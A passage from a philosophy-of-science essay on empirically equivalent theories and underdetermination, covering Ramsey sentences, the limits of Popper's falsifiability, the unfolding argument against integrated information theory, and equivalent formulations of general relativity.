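The other way to avoid choosing is to deny that there are two theories. Henri Poincaré took this view of geometry. Suppose surveyors measure the triangle between three mountaintops and find that its angles add up to 180 degrees. They can say that space is Euclidean, as in school geometry, and light travels in straight lines, or that space is curved and some force bends the light by just enough to hide the curvature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, Poincaré held that there is no fact about which description is right, and that we choose the one that makes physics easier.

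The logical positivists' verification theory of meaning implies that any two theories that agree on every observation mean the same thing, however different they sound, because we would verify them in the same way. Norton also suspects that many supposed rivals are one theory in two formulations, but his reasons don't depend on this theory of meaning.

The verification theory of meaning works well for "this is blue", which we can check by looking, but badly for "this is an electron". Rudolf Carnap spent years trying to define terms like "electron" using only words for observable things, and failed. He eventually said that a theoretical term gets its meaning from its role in the theory. "Electron" then means, roughly, whatever does the things attributed to electrons in the theory.

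The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already found a way to write a whole theory like this. Take a toy theory of rods with two laws:

1. Every rubbed rod is charged.
2. Every charged rod attracts paper.

We can see whether someone has rubbed a rod and whether it attracts paper, but "charged" is a theoretical term. To form the Ramsey sentence, join the laws with "and", replace "charged" with a variable *X*, and put "there is a property *X* such that" in front:

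There is a property *X* such that every rubbed rod has *X*, and every rod with *X* attracts paper.

In symbols, this is ∃X [∀r (Rubbed(r) → X(r)) ∧ ∀r (X(r) → Attracts(r))].

Suppose somebody else thinks that every rubbed rod is haunted and that every haunted rod attracts paper. This theory has the same Ramsey sentence as the physicist's. If the Ramsey sentence gives the whole content of a theory, then the physicist and the ghost hunter agree and are just using different words.

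The Ramsey sentence implies that every rubbed rod attracts paper, and the reverse also holds. If every rubbed rod attracts paper, then the property of being rubbed can serve as *X*, since every rubbed rod is rubbed and every rubbed rod attracts paper. So the Ramsey sentence is true whenever its one observable consequence is true, and it no longer requires anything to be charged.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a general version of this problem against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that physics reveals only the structure of the unobservable world. Suppose that, according to a theory, five invisible particles form a chain, each pulling the next. If we replace "pulls" with a variable, we are left with the claim that some relation arranges five invisible things in a chain. But we can list any five things in any order, and "comes just before on the list" is such a relation, so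 the claim is true if there are at least five invisible things. Newman's objection to Ramsey sentences is that, beyond their observable consequences, they imply almost nothing except how many unobservable things there are.

A realist could insist that *X* must be a genuine physical property or relation and not just any list, but a verificationist can't, because we can't tell by observation which ones are genuine. A verificationist may not want to, either. Newman's result undermines the hope that the Ramsey sentence would preserve what physicists say about electrons, but it is roughly what you would expect if you already thought that a theory had only observable content.

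Still, a theory's wording matters when scientists combine it with other theories. Suppose physicists learn that charged objects make the leaves of an electroscope spread apart. They can combine this with the first theory of the rods to predict that rubbed rods will do so too. They can't predict this from the ghost theory unless they also assume that haunted things are charged. Hilary Putnam used the practice of combining theories to argue against the positivists. They can reply that we should compare only complete accounts of the world, with nothing left to add. The story of the planted fossils can meet this condition if Satan also forges everything else that paleontologists might consult.

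### The button

Suppose there are two theories about a button. The first says that pressing it gives you a dollar and does nothing else. The second says that pressing it also makes someone suffer, and that nobody can ever observe this person. Both theories predict that you will get a dollar if you press the button. But most people would press it if they believed the first theory, and wouldn't if they believed the second. If the theories meant the same thing, it's hard to see how they could justify different actions.

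A verificationist can reply that we learned the word "suffer" from people who cry, flinch and ask for help. The second theory uses the word but rules out every possible sign of suffering, so on this view the word no longer describes anything. We hesitate because the word still upsets us, but the verificationist holds that the two theories have the same implications for what we should do.

This is consistent but hard to accept. People can suffer without showing it, and we don't usually think their suffering becomes less real as the signs get fainter. The verificationist could say instead that the victim observes the pain, so the theories do differ about a possible observation. That is much more plausible, but it means theories can differ in meaning even if none of us could ever tell them apart. This reply would also explain why it matters whether the colonists on Yudkowsky's spaceship survive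 beyond the horizon.

Anyone who argues that the button might just as well make an unobservable person happy, so that the two possibilities cancel out, concedes that the theories differ. The argument may still be a good reason to press the button.

Van Fraassen takes the second theory literally, so he can accept that it means what it says about the victim. The difficulty for his view is that you have to decide whether to press the button even if you withhold belief about whether the victim exists. He would count the first theory's simplicity as a reason to use it, but convenience is a poor reason to risk hurting someone, so you would want to know how likely it is that the victim exists.

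The verificationist's answer about the planted fossils depends on which observations count. If they include what someone could have seen in the Mesozoic, the story and paleontology mean different things, and we still have to ask which is true. If only evidence available from now on counts, both mean that the bones are where they are. The story is then no more false or unscientific than paleontology, and its only fault is that it is longer. But paleontologists who say that dinosaurs lived would then also be talking only about bones, and few of them would agree that this is all they mean.

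## What falsifiability can and cannot exclude as a matter of logic

If two theories predict the same observations, Popper's criterion can't tell them apart, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let F(T) be the set of a theory T's potential falsifiers, the basic statements that contradict it. T is falsifiable if F(T) has at least one member. Now take a second theory R that forbids exactly the same observations, so that

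F(R) = F(T)

F(R) is empty exactly when F(T) is, so R is falsifiable if and only if T is. The rest of R's content does not affect whether R is falsifiable, however absurd that content may be.

The story that a deceiver somehow planted the fossils fails Popper's criterion because it is compatible with finding any bones in any rock. But a version in which the deceiver put every bone exactly where paleontologists should expect it passes, because it rules out the same finds as paleontology does, such as a horse in the same undisturbed rock as a tyrannosaur.

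Anyone can write a parasitic rival to any theory T by claiming that "T is false, but everything we observe will be as if T were true." Any observation that would refute T would also refute the rival, so Popper's criterion can't exclude the rival without excluding T.

### Observable by whom

One might object that the two theories don't forbid the same things, because the fossil story forbids a living tyrannosaur in the Cretaceous and paleontology doesn't. Whether this difference matters depends on what "observable" means.

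In what seems to be his last statement on the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper required only that a theory contradict a report of some event that is logically possible to observe. A living tyrannosaur meets this condition, since someone could have been there to see it. So even the vague story is falsifiable if it says there were no dinosaurs. The chemists' supernova is falsifiable too, because an observer near the star could see that it hadn't exploded. Carroll likewise argues that theories of other universes make definite claims that we could conceive of checking. On this reading, falsifiability excludes tautologies, hopelessly vague theories and a few oddities like van Fraassen's drifting universe, but hardly any of the theories that physicists complain about.

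Suppose instead that "observable" means observable by us, from now on. This excludes claims about the supernova and about any universe that never affects ours. But the claim that tyrannosaurs lived in the Cretaceous, taken alone, doesn't forbid anything we could now observe either. It could be true even if nobody had ever found a bone, because most animals leave no fossils. Paleontologists must add assumptions about how fossils form before they can predict anything, and a defender of the fossil story can likewise add assumptions about the deceiver.

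Carroll describes a model in which universes form like bubbles in a rapidly expanding space. If bubbles form often enough, others should have collided with ours and left circular marks in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation from the early universe. Cosmologists have looked for these marks, but if bubbles form rarely, there may be none to find. Carroll thinks it would be strange for the same idea to be scientific at one rate and unscientific at another.

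Popper seems to have used "falsifiability" in both ways. If it is purely a matter of logic, a theory's status can't change over time, yet he also wrote that a metaphysical idea can later become a testable theory.

One compromise is to call an event observable if light from it could have reached us. Dinosaurs would then be observable, but regions beyond the cosmic horizon would not. The fossil story would still be falsifiable, because it denies that there were any dinosaurs to see. And the claim that Yudkowsky's spaceship still exists would stop being scientific when the ship crossed the horizon, although nothing would have happened to the ship.

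A Popperian can reply that the logical criterion is only part of Popper's view, and that his rules of method deal with the fossil story. If paleontologists find a fossil that contradicts their current theory, and the deceiver was copying that theory, the find refutes the story too. Its supporters can accept this, or wait for a new theory and say that the deceiver was copying that one all along. Doing this every time protects the story from refutation, which Popper's rules forbid.

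This is a good reply to people who would defend the story whatever happened. It doesn't work against someone who commits to the version that copies today's paleontology and promises to give it up if paleontology fails, because that person follows every rule. Popper also let scientists keep a well-tested theory until they had a good reason to drop it. Paleontologists therefore needn't adopt the story, but people who had grown up with it would have no reason to switch either.

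### Untestable additions

Another limit of the criterion follows from logic. If A implies B, any observation that contradicts B also contradicts A. A stronger claim therefore has all the potential falsifiers of any weaker claim it implies, and perhaps more.

Let T be a falsifiable theory and U any claim at all. "T and U" implies T, so whatever contradicts T also contradicts "T and U". The combined theory is therefore falsifiable even if U has no observable consequences. For example, if a chemist mixed an acid with a base and got no salt, the result would refute both ordinary chemistry and the theory that the reaction makes salt and water and blows up a star. The combined theory would still be falsifiable if the added claim were that the reaction makes an undetectable sound.

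Requiring every part of a theory to be falsifiable separately doesn't solve the problem, because theories don't come divided into parts. Chemists could state as a single law that every neutralisation produces salt, water and a supernova. The requirement would also exclude much good science, because many hypotheses, including Newton's law of gravitation, predict nothing without auxiliary assumptions.

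A better test is whether removing a part changes what the theory forbids. Without Newton's law, astronomers can no longer predict where Uranus will be, but the chemists would expect the same results in their flasks without the supernova.

The same test counts against the claim that dinosaurs lived. Paleontologists could drop that claim, say only that bones will turn up where they would be if dinosaurs had lived, and still rule out the same finds. A defender of testability who wants to drop the claim about the supernova but keep the one about dinosaurs needs another reason, perhaps that dinosaurs explain the bones and the supernova doesn't explain the salt.

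### Negations, consequences and probabilities

Adding to a falsifiable claim can't make it unfalsifiable, but weakening it can. The philosopher Carl Hempel noticed that the negation of a falsifiable statement, or a conclusion drawn from it, can be unfalsifiable, and Norton illustrates this with two examples from physics.

"All electrons are spin one half" is falsifiable, because one electron with a different spin (a kind of built-in rotation) would refute it. No observation could refute its negation, "There exists an electron that is not spin one half", because nobody can check every electron. If scientific claims must be falsifiable, a physicist who wonders whether the law might be false has, as Norton puts it, inadvertently stopped doing science.

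Norton's other example is the claim that a planet called Vulcan, with a suitable mass and orbit, lets Newton's theory account for Mercury's motion. Astronomers could test this by looking for the planet. The claim implies that there is some way for Newton's theory to account for Mercury's motion. This weaker statement isn't falsifiable, because no matter how many attempts fail, one that nobody has thought of might succeed.

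The same thing happens with the observation that would refute the law about electrons. "There is an electron with a different spin in this apparatus now" is a basic statement, which Popper counted as scientific. It implies that such an electron exists somewhere, a claim he would not have counted as scientific.

Popper could accept all of this. He never said that unfalsifiable statements were meaningless or false, and scientists can usually replace a bare claim that something exists with a more specific one, as Le Verrier did when he told Galle where to find Neptune. All of this is more awkward for anyone who uses the criterion to decide which questions belong to science, because if "yes" is a scientific answer to a question, we would expect "no" to be one too.

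Statements about probability raise a different problem. If a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, it could still land heads a hundred times in a row, so strictly speaking no series of tosses contradicts the statement. Quantum mechanics mostly predicts probabilities, so the problem affects some of the best-tested science. Popper recognised this and called the problem a touchstone for his theory.

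In 1843 Antoine Augustin Cournot proposed treating very unlikely events as impossible. But every particular sequence of a hundred fair coin tosses has the same probability, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and one of them has to happen. Scientists therefore need to decide in advance which unlikely results will count against a theory, such as more than 80 heads. This works well in practice, but it is a decision about method, and it doesn't help to choose between empirically equivalent theories, which agree on the probability of every result.

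### An expert who knows nothing

American courts use falsifiability to assess expert witnesses as well as theories. It is part of the Daubert standard, which comes from a 1993 Supreme Court case and is meant to keep out "junk science". In *Falsifiability*, the economists Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) proved that, in their model, requiring falsifiability can't expose an expert who is bluffing.

In the model, a tester called Alice wants to know the odds of future events. Bob may know them or may know nothing. Alice follows Popper and accepts only a falsifiable theory, which here means one that, whatever has happened so far, rules out some continuation. She pays Bob a reward for the theory, and he pays a penalty if something it ruled out ever happens.

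Suppose Alice is going to draw one ball from an urn. There are ten possible colours, some of which may be missing from the urn. Bob must rule out one of the ten. He gets $20 for doing so but pays $100 if Alice draws that colour. If he has looked in the urn, he can choose the rarest colour, or a missing one, which makes up at most a tenth of the balls. The penalty then costs him at most $10 on average, so he expects to make at least $10.

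If Bob hasn't looked and always fears the worst, he won't want to name any particular colour, because it could be the one Alice draws. But he can choose a colour at random. Whatever she draws, there is only a one in ten chance that he named it, so he also expects to make $10. Alice could deter him by raising the penalty above $200, but that would also deter a real expert who had looked and found equal numbers of all ten colours.

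Collecting more data makes it harder for Alice to catch Bob. Say she watches an endless series of coin tosses. Bob divides them into blocks of 10 tosses, then 11, then 12, and so on. For each block, he picks one sequence of heads and tails at random and says that it won't occur there. His theory is falsifiable, because there is always another block in which a forbidden sequence could turn up. But however the coin lands, his chance of being wrong is 1/2¹⁰ in the first block, 1/2¹¹ in the second, and so on. These chances add up to 1/512, and he can make the total as small as he likes by starting with longer blocks. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any reward and any penalty, an ignorant Bob can choose his theory so that his expected payoff is positive whatever happens.

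Some of the assumptions are extreme, but they make the result more surprising. Alice never runs out of data or stops testing, and Bob judges each plan by the worst possible data. Other assumptions are essential. Bob has to be able to choose at random, the data can't depend on his choice, and he has to care about his average payoff across the theories he might have picked. Alice also can't reject a theory as implausible, because she has no idea which theories are plausible.

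Popper would probably have objected that a good theory forbids a great deal and Bob's forbids almost nothing. If Alice asked for three colours to be ruled out instead of one, a real expert who had seen equal numbers of every colour would need a better reward or a smaller penalty, and an ignorant Bob could accept the same terms. An honest expert can't offer a theory that forbids much if the world is unpredictable.

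Paying Bob when the data support his theory doesn't expose him either, but Olszewski and Sandroni found a contract that does. Alice watches a series of swans, and Bob gives her a theory about their colours. Under any such theory, it is very unlikely that the first non-white swan will appear only after an extremely long run of white ones. Alice works out how long the run must be for this to be very unlikely under Bob's theory. She pays him a small sum, and fines him if the first non-white swan appears after a run at least that long. If Bob knows the true odds, he has little to fear. If he doesn't, he has to worry about a run so long that he would be fined for almost any theory he might have picked.

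This contract punishes Bob for an outcome that is unlikely but not impossible under his theory, so it isn't falsification in Popper's sense. It also relies on Bob's pessimism, since a more optimistic fraud might take the money. The result about falsifiability holds for optimistic frauds too.

Later work changes the assumptions. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that falsifiability can identify worthless theories if an informed expert can acquire more information. This could help with the urn, because an expert who could find out which ball was coming would accept a penalty large enough to deter someone who was guessing. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) restricts the kinds of theory an expert may offer. The expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies,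 a test that a real expert passes and an ignorant one can't cheat.

### Integrated information theory

Consciousness researchers have been arguing about many of these problems since 2019 because of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first outlined in 2004. According to the theory, how conscious a system is depends on a number called φ (phi), which measures how far the system's parts work together as a whole. This number depends on how the parts affect one another, not on what the system does. In a feed-forward network, signals travel in only one direction, so φ is zero and the network doesn't count as conscious, however intelligently it behaves. A recurrent network has loops, so φ is above zero and the network counts as at least slightly conscious.

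Nearly half of those who answered a survey at the field's main conference called the theory definitely or probably promising, according to an essay in Nautilus.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, contend that the theory is either false or outside science. Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness using physical measurements that depend on people's reports of their experience.
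2. For any recurrent network, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two networks without looking inside them.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance which brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

The theory's supporters can either accept that the feed-forward network might be conscious, which makes the theory false, or insist that it isn't, which no experiment can support.

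The second premise is a mathematical result that the theory's supporters accept. In a recurrent network, loops let a part's past state affect what happens later. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, a 2014 paper setting out a version of the theory, shows how to get the same effect without loops by passing each state along a chain of extra units, one for each time step. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a general theorem for one class of networks. It states that a feed-forward network with *n*(*T* + 1) units and zero integrated information can reproduce the behaviour of an *n*-unit network over *T* steps. For example, reproducing a four-unit network's behaviour over 100 steps would take 404 units.

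Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient still says the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears. They also describe how to build a network that reports seeing a cat when, according to the theory, it is experiencing the smell of ham.

They think that theories based on what the brain does avoid the problem. One is global workspace theory, according to which we become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. A feed-forward network could do that too, so both networks would count as conscious under the theory.

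Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, reply that the problem affects far more theories. Researchers test a theory by comparing the experience it predicts, usually from a brain scan, with the experience they infer from a person's report. Suppose the two kinds of data are independent, so that the inside of a system can change while its reports stay the same. Then we can change the inside until the theory predicts a different experience. The researchers will still infer the same experience, so at least one of the predictions must disagree with it. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either all inferences from reports are wrong or the theory is already false.

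A theory can avoid this by tying its predictions strictly to reports or behaviour, but then its predictions can never conflict with that evidence, and nothing can refute it. Kleiner and Hoel suggest that global workspace theory may have this problem. If so, it escapes the unfolding argument but is untestable.

Both arguments depend on trusting reports from very unusual systems. We believe people who say they are in pain partly because they resemble us, and it isn't obvious that we should believe a feed-forward network just because it produces the same words. Some critics also reject the fourth premise. If researchers learned from human reports which brain activity goes with consciousness, they might use that activity to judge systems whose reports they didn't trust.

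Studies find that an approximate measure of φ is low in coma patients and high in people who are awake. Doerig and colleagues reply that this may be because recurrent networks are usually more compact, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. In humans, φ could correlate with consciousness without being the same thing.

Another defence is that each of us knows our own experience directly, without relying on reports. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) respond that if the theory is true, what people say about their experience may have nothing to do with what they experience. But the theory takes its axioms from those reports, so anyone who accepts the theory has to doubt its axioms.

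Supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory agreed to test their theories against each other, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The two sides and a neutral group of researchers settled the predictions before collecting the data. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images, such as faces and letters, for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with scanners or implanted electrodes.

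Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as an image was visible. The researchers found the lasting activity but not the lasting synchrony. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing, and the front of the brain carried less information about the images than these theorists had expected. The researchers announced the first results in June 2023, and that September the philosopher Bayne (2023) called them inconclusive.

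The same month, 124 academics posted an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they say that even plants may be conscious on some interpretations of the theory. They say the label should apply until researchers can test the theory as a whole and not "just some hand-picked auxiliary components trivially shared by many others". They didn't claim that the theory lacked intellectual merit. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the label inflammatory.

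The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) and many colleagues, including Doerig, argued that the theory is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the theory starts from subjective experience but explains it in objective, testable terms. They blamed the attack on a crisis in the dominant view, which explains consciousness by what a system computes. The New York Times (2025) quotes their verdict that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". In the same exchange, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) assessed the charge critically and looked for lessons for the field.

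The theory, together with the assumptions its supporters used to predict brain activity, is falsifiable, because one of its predictions failed. But a falsifiable theory can still contain an untestable addition, which is essentially what the critics say about the claim that feed-forward networks are never conscious. So there is no contradiction when a review of the field, *Illuminating consciousness*, describes the theory as empirically grounded but says that some of its claims are contested as unfalsifiable.

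Whether we can test in principle the claim that feed-forward networks are unconscious depends again on who has to make the observation. If such a network were conscious, it could know this from its own experience, and the theory would be false. If the observation has to be ours, we can't test whether the network is conscious or unconscious, so the critics can't use untestability to argue that it is conscious.

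The theory's supporters could instead defend the claim as Yudkowsky defends the spaceship beyond the horizon. If φ turned out to be the best explanation of when people are conscious, they could reasonably apply it to systems whose reports nobody can check. But they would first need successful predictions that depend on consciousness being integrated information. If other theories make the same predictions about human brains, as the letter says, those predictions don't show that a feed-forward network is unconscious.

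## Whether real theories ever have rivals with identical predictions

The planted fossils and the chemists' supernova are thought experiments. If theories had empirically equivalent rivals only in thought experiments, scientists could leave the subject to philosophers. But some philosophers have argued that every scientific theory has such rivals, and that this threatens scientific knowledge in general. Their argument goes like this:

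1. Every scientific theory has rivals that contradict it but are empirically equivalent to it.
2. Evidence supports empirically equivalent theories equally well.
3. So evidence never justifies believing one theory and not its rivals.

Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, describes underdetermination as one of the main arguments against scientific realism. The argument draws mostly on the work of the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Bas van Fraassen, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a mistake to think van Fraassen used it to show that we must limit our beliefs.

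Quine extended Duhem's point about failed predictions from physics to all our beliefs. Suppose you believe there are brick houses on Elm Street, but you look and see none. You can give up the belief, or decide that you are on the wrong street, that you don't know what brick looks like, or even that you are hallucinating. Quine concluded that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

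In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which the wave theory of light predicted and the particle theory ruled out. Defenders of the particle theory could have blamed his rotating mirror or proposed a new force that acts on light in water. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, objects that a theory repaired this way only fits the data already collected, which is much weaker than empirical equivalence. He sees no reason to think the repaired theory is as well supported as the original. Tulodziecki points out that its defenders could repair it again after every failure, so some rival would always fit the data so far.

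In van Fraassen's example of the drifting universe, there is a different theory for every speed and direction of drift, and all of them make identical predictions. Newton knew that nobody could measure the drift, though he believed the universe was at rest.

The example doesn't show much about other theories. The philosopher John Earman finds it uninteresting because all the versions agree on what space, time and motion are. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, says that each version adds a claim about the universe's absolute velocity to Newton's theory, which itself implies that nobody could have evidence for the claim. A sensible Newtonian can drop the claim. People who chose the wrong velocity would still be right about almost everything else.

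### Whether equivalence lasts

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises in 1991. Against the first, they argued that nobody can make a final list of a theory's observable consequences, because new instruments change what we can observe and the auxiliary assumptions used to derive predictions also change. Two theories with identical predictions today may have different ones later, so any judgment that they are equivalent is provisional.

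Even absolute velocity might have become measurable. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled at a fixed speed through a motionless ether. If the ether had been at rest in absolute space, physicists could have measured the Earth's absolute velocity by comparing the speed of light in different directions. Van Fraassen's theories would then no longer have made identical predictions. Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether but did not detect it.

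A defender of the argument can reply that the ether might have been drifting along with everything else. The comparison is then between two complete accounts of the world, which cover light and the ether as well as Newton's mechanics. Many philosophers answer Laudan and Leplin this way, by applying equivalence to whole systems that include all their auxiliary assumptions. Others say that losing a particular rival doesn't matter as long as there is always another.

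### Rivals made to order

Laudan and Leplin allowed that some theories have equivalent rivals, but wanted evidence in each case. André Kukla thought the only way to prove that every theory has one was to find a recipe for making a rival to any theory. The simplest recipe gives the parasitic rival described earlier. In another, the world obeys the theory when someone is observing it and behaves differently when nobody is. In a third, powerful beings have made an exact copy of our universe, which depends on a machine that they occasionally switch off for repairs.

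Critics doubt that these rivals are real theories. The parasitic rival doesn't explain anything, and we can only find out what it predicts by working out what the original theory predicts. This objection is weaker against the story of the machine, which describes what exists and explains why we observe what we do.

Stanford's objection also applies to the machine. He says that Kukla's rivals are versions of the demon that René Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything. Such a demon would give us as much reason to doubt that rocks and trees exist as to doubt that electrons do, so it poses no special problem for science. Tulodziecki sees a trade-off. A recipe that produces rivals to every theory also produces rivals to every other belief about the world, while rivals that raise a problem for one particular theory are hard to find.

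Stanford is right that Descartes's deceiving demon is no more a problem for science than for the rest of our knowledge. But his objection doesn't explain why we should disbelieve in such demons, or why the planted-fossil story is wrong, even if both questions have the same answer.

### Whether evidence supports equivalents equally

Laudan and Leplin made two points against the second premise. One is that a correct prediction doesn't always support a theory. The theory that coffee cures colds predicts that your cold will clear up after you drink coffee for several days, but colds clear up without coffee too.

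They also argue that evidence can support a theory that doesn't predict it. If a broad theory implies two separate hypotheses, evidence for one supports the broad theory and so indirectly supports the other. Their example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. They say that atomic theory didn't imply Brownian motion, but that Brownian motion supported statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of huge numbers of particles, and so supported atomic theory as well. A rival that matched all of atomic theory's own predictions, but had no connection with statistical mechanics, would have gained no support from Brownian motion.

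Samir Okasha objected that this argument relies on incompatible principles of confirmation. It assumes that support can pass from a prediction up to a theory that implies it, and then down to the theory's other consequences. If this always worked, the salt in the chemists' flask would support the theory that the reaction makes salt and a supernova, and would therefore be evidence that a star had exploded. Laudan and Leplin therefore need to say when support passes down.

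In Bayesian terms, two theories can imply exactly the same observations and still differ in how probable they make some further observation that neither implies. Brownian motion, for example, might be more probable if atoms exist than if the rival theory is true, and it would then favour atoms. But such theories are not equivalent in the stricter sense of giving every possible observation the same probability. When theories are equivalent in that sense, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so even indirect evidence can't favour one over the other. Kukla can design his rivals to meet this stricter standard, so this part of Laudan and Leplin's reply doesn't affect them.

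The second premise is therefore true of strictly equivalent theories, but the conclusion doesn't follow if prior probabilities can justify believing one of those theories.

### One theory in two forms

In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) calls the claim that evidence always underdetermines theory little more than speculation, and thinks the examples philosophers give tend to undermine it. Wolf and Read report his argument that if we can easily prove two theories are empirically equivalent, we can't rule out that they are the same theory in different words.

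A proof that two theories make identical predictions usually shows how to translate one into the other. In van Fraassen's example, the translation adds the same velocity to everything. This changes absolute velocity but leaves every prediction the same, so we may suspect that absolute velocity doesn't describe anything real. Without a simple translation between two theories, it would be much harder to prove that they agree about every possible observation.

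We can then look for a version of the theory that leaves out the idle part. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that such a version isn't guaranteed to exist, and that even if it does, we need strong assumptions about how theories get their meaning to conclude that the original two were really one.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) point out that Norton's argument conflicts with Laudan and Leplin's. Norton's implies that we should presume equivalent theories are the same theory, whereas Laudan and Leplin's implies that we should never call them the same, because a later discovery might lead them to make different predictions.

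Quine proposed that two texts express the same theory if we can turn one into the other by reinterpreting its terms, as we could with a physics textbook and a copy that swapped the words "electron" and "proton" throughout. But Magnus argues in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals* that this test gives the wrong answer in important cases.

Norton's argument doesn't rule out the planted-fossil story as a rival to paleontology. It is easy to prove that the story matches paleontology's predictions, because we invented it to match them, but a world that once had dinosaurs differs from one that never did. His argument works best for theories that differ only in a superfluous quantity, such as absolute velocity.

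### Rivals nobody has thought of

Stanford thinks philosophers have worried too much about exact equivalence. He thinks the more serious danger is that theories nobody has thought of yet fit our present evidence just as well. John Stuart Mill suggested in the nineteenth century that there might be many such hypotheses that our minds are "unfitted to conceive".

Stanford's evidence comes from history. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to the theories of the twentieth century. Each time, he says, the evidence for the old theory also supported the later one, which nobody had imagined at the time. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers trying to explain Mercury's orbit couldn't consider general relativity, because nobody had thought of it.

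Stanford accepts that history can't prove our own theories have such rivals. The rivals he has in mind also make some different predictions, so once someone thinks of one, physicists can usually look for a test. His argument is a good reason to be less confident in present theories and to keep looking for alternatives, but it gives no reason to think the search is hopeless.

In *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, Boge uses temporary rivals to make a stronger case against realism. A theory implies each of its parts, so it can't be more probable than its least probable part. Suppose a rival leaves out one of these parts and fits the evidence at least as well. Boge argues that the evidence then doesn't support that part, so the whole theory can never become more probable than that part was to begin with.

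Realists can reply that we should believe only the parts of a theory that survive when another replaces it. Boge says they must then count a fact about the history of theories as evidence about the world. He thinks the worry about rivals with identical predictions mostly amounts to general scepticism, and he tentatively offers the competing accounts of quantum mechanics as the only interesting real example.

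### Gravity without curvature

Gravitational physics has another possible example of rival theories with identical predictions. It involves three geometric properties that a space can have. If a space has curvature, an arrow carried around a closed path and always kept parallel to itself can come back pointing in a different direction. If the space has non-metricity, the arrow's length can change along the way. If the space has torsion, small parallelograms don't quite close.

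General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime. *Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle* (Mancini, Tino and Capozziello, 2025) discusses two other versions, which replace curvature with torsion or non-metricity. Physicists derive each version's equations from a quantity called its action. The three actions differ only by terms at the boundary of spacetime, which don't affect the equations. All three versions therefore have the same solutions, including the one that describes the space around a star. Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight support them equally, so neither is evidence that spacetime is curved.

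Mancini and colleagues nevertheless think the versions may differ on the equivalence principle, which says roughly that the effects of gravity disappear for someone in free fall. General relativity assumes this principle. The other two versions don't, though physicists can recover it from them. Mancini and colleagues suggest that the principle might not be fundamental and could fail at some level nobody has tested. Experiments have checked a weak form of it, that different bodies fall alike, to about one part in 10¹⁵.

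But Mancini and colleagues say that neither alternative predicts a failure of the principle. If physicists found one, they would have to change general relativity, and probably the other two theories as well, because the equations are the same. Mancini and colleagues also argue that the principle is less likely to be fundamental because two of the three equally successful theories don't assume it. Counting theories this way is not very persuasive, since physicists are interested in the other two precisely because they reproduce general relativity.

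A better reason to distinguish the three is that they lead to different new theories. Physicists who want to explain dark energy or dark matter sometimes replace the main quantity in the action with a more complicated function of it. In the curvature version, this produces equations with fourth derivatives, while the equations of the other two still have none above second order, so the new theories are no longer equivalent. Laudan and Leplin would have expected roughly this. Norton could reply that general relativity is still one theory, which physicists have written in three ways and modified differently in each case.

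### Universes that no observer could tell apart

General relativity has a second kind of underdetermination, which concerns the universe as a whole. An observer can only see events whose light has had time to arrive. Suppose space goes on forever in one universe and repeats in another, as in a video game where a spaceship leaves the screen on the right and comes back on the left. In a small repeating universe, astronomers could see the same galaxy in several directions. But if the universe is large enough and its expansion is accelerating, light never travels all the way around it. Observers would then see the same things in both universes, wherever they were and however long they lived.

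In 2009 John Manchak proved that almost every spacetime allowed by general relativity has a counterpart with a different overall structure, such that whatever an observer in the first could see, some observer in the second could see too. David Malament had studied such pairs in the 1970s. The exceptions to Manchak's result are strange spacetimes that lie entirely in some observer's past. Manchak constructs the counterpart by joining copies of the original spacetime together.

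According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Earman counts cases like this as serious examples of underdetermination. Norton's suggestion doesn't help much here, because "space is infinite" and "space is finite" are not two ways of saying the same thing. We also can't dismiss the rivals as parasitic, since both universes obey Einstein's equations in the ordinary way.

For the same reason, these pairs give us no grounds to doubt general relativity. They show at most that we can't learn the overall shape of the universe from observation. Cosmologists can still assume that space continues beyond the horizon much as it does here, but nobody will ever be able to check that assumption.

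### Dark energy and the end of the universe

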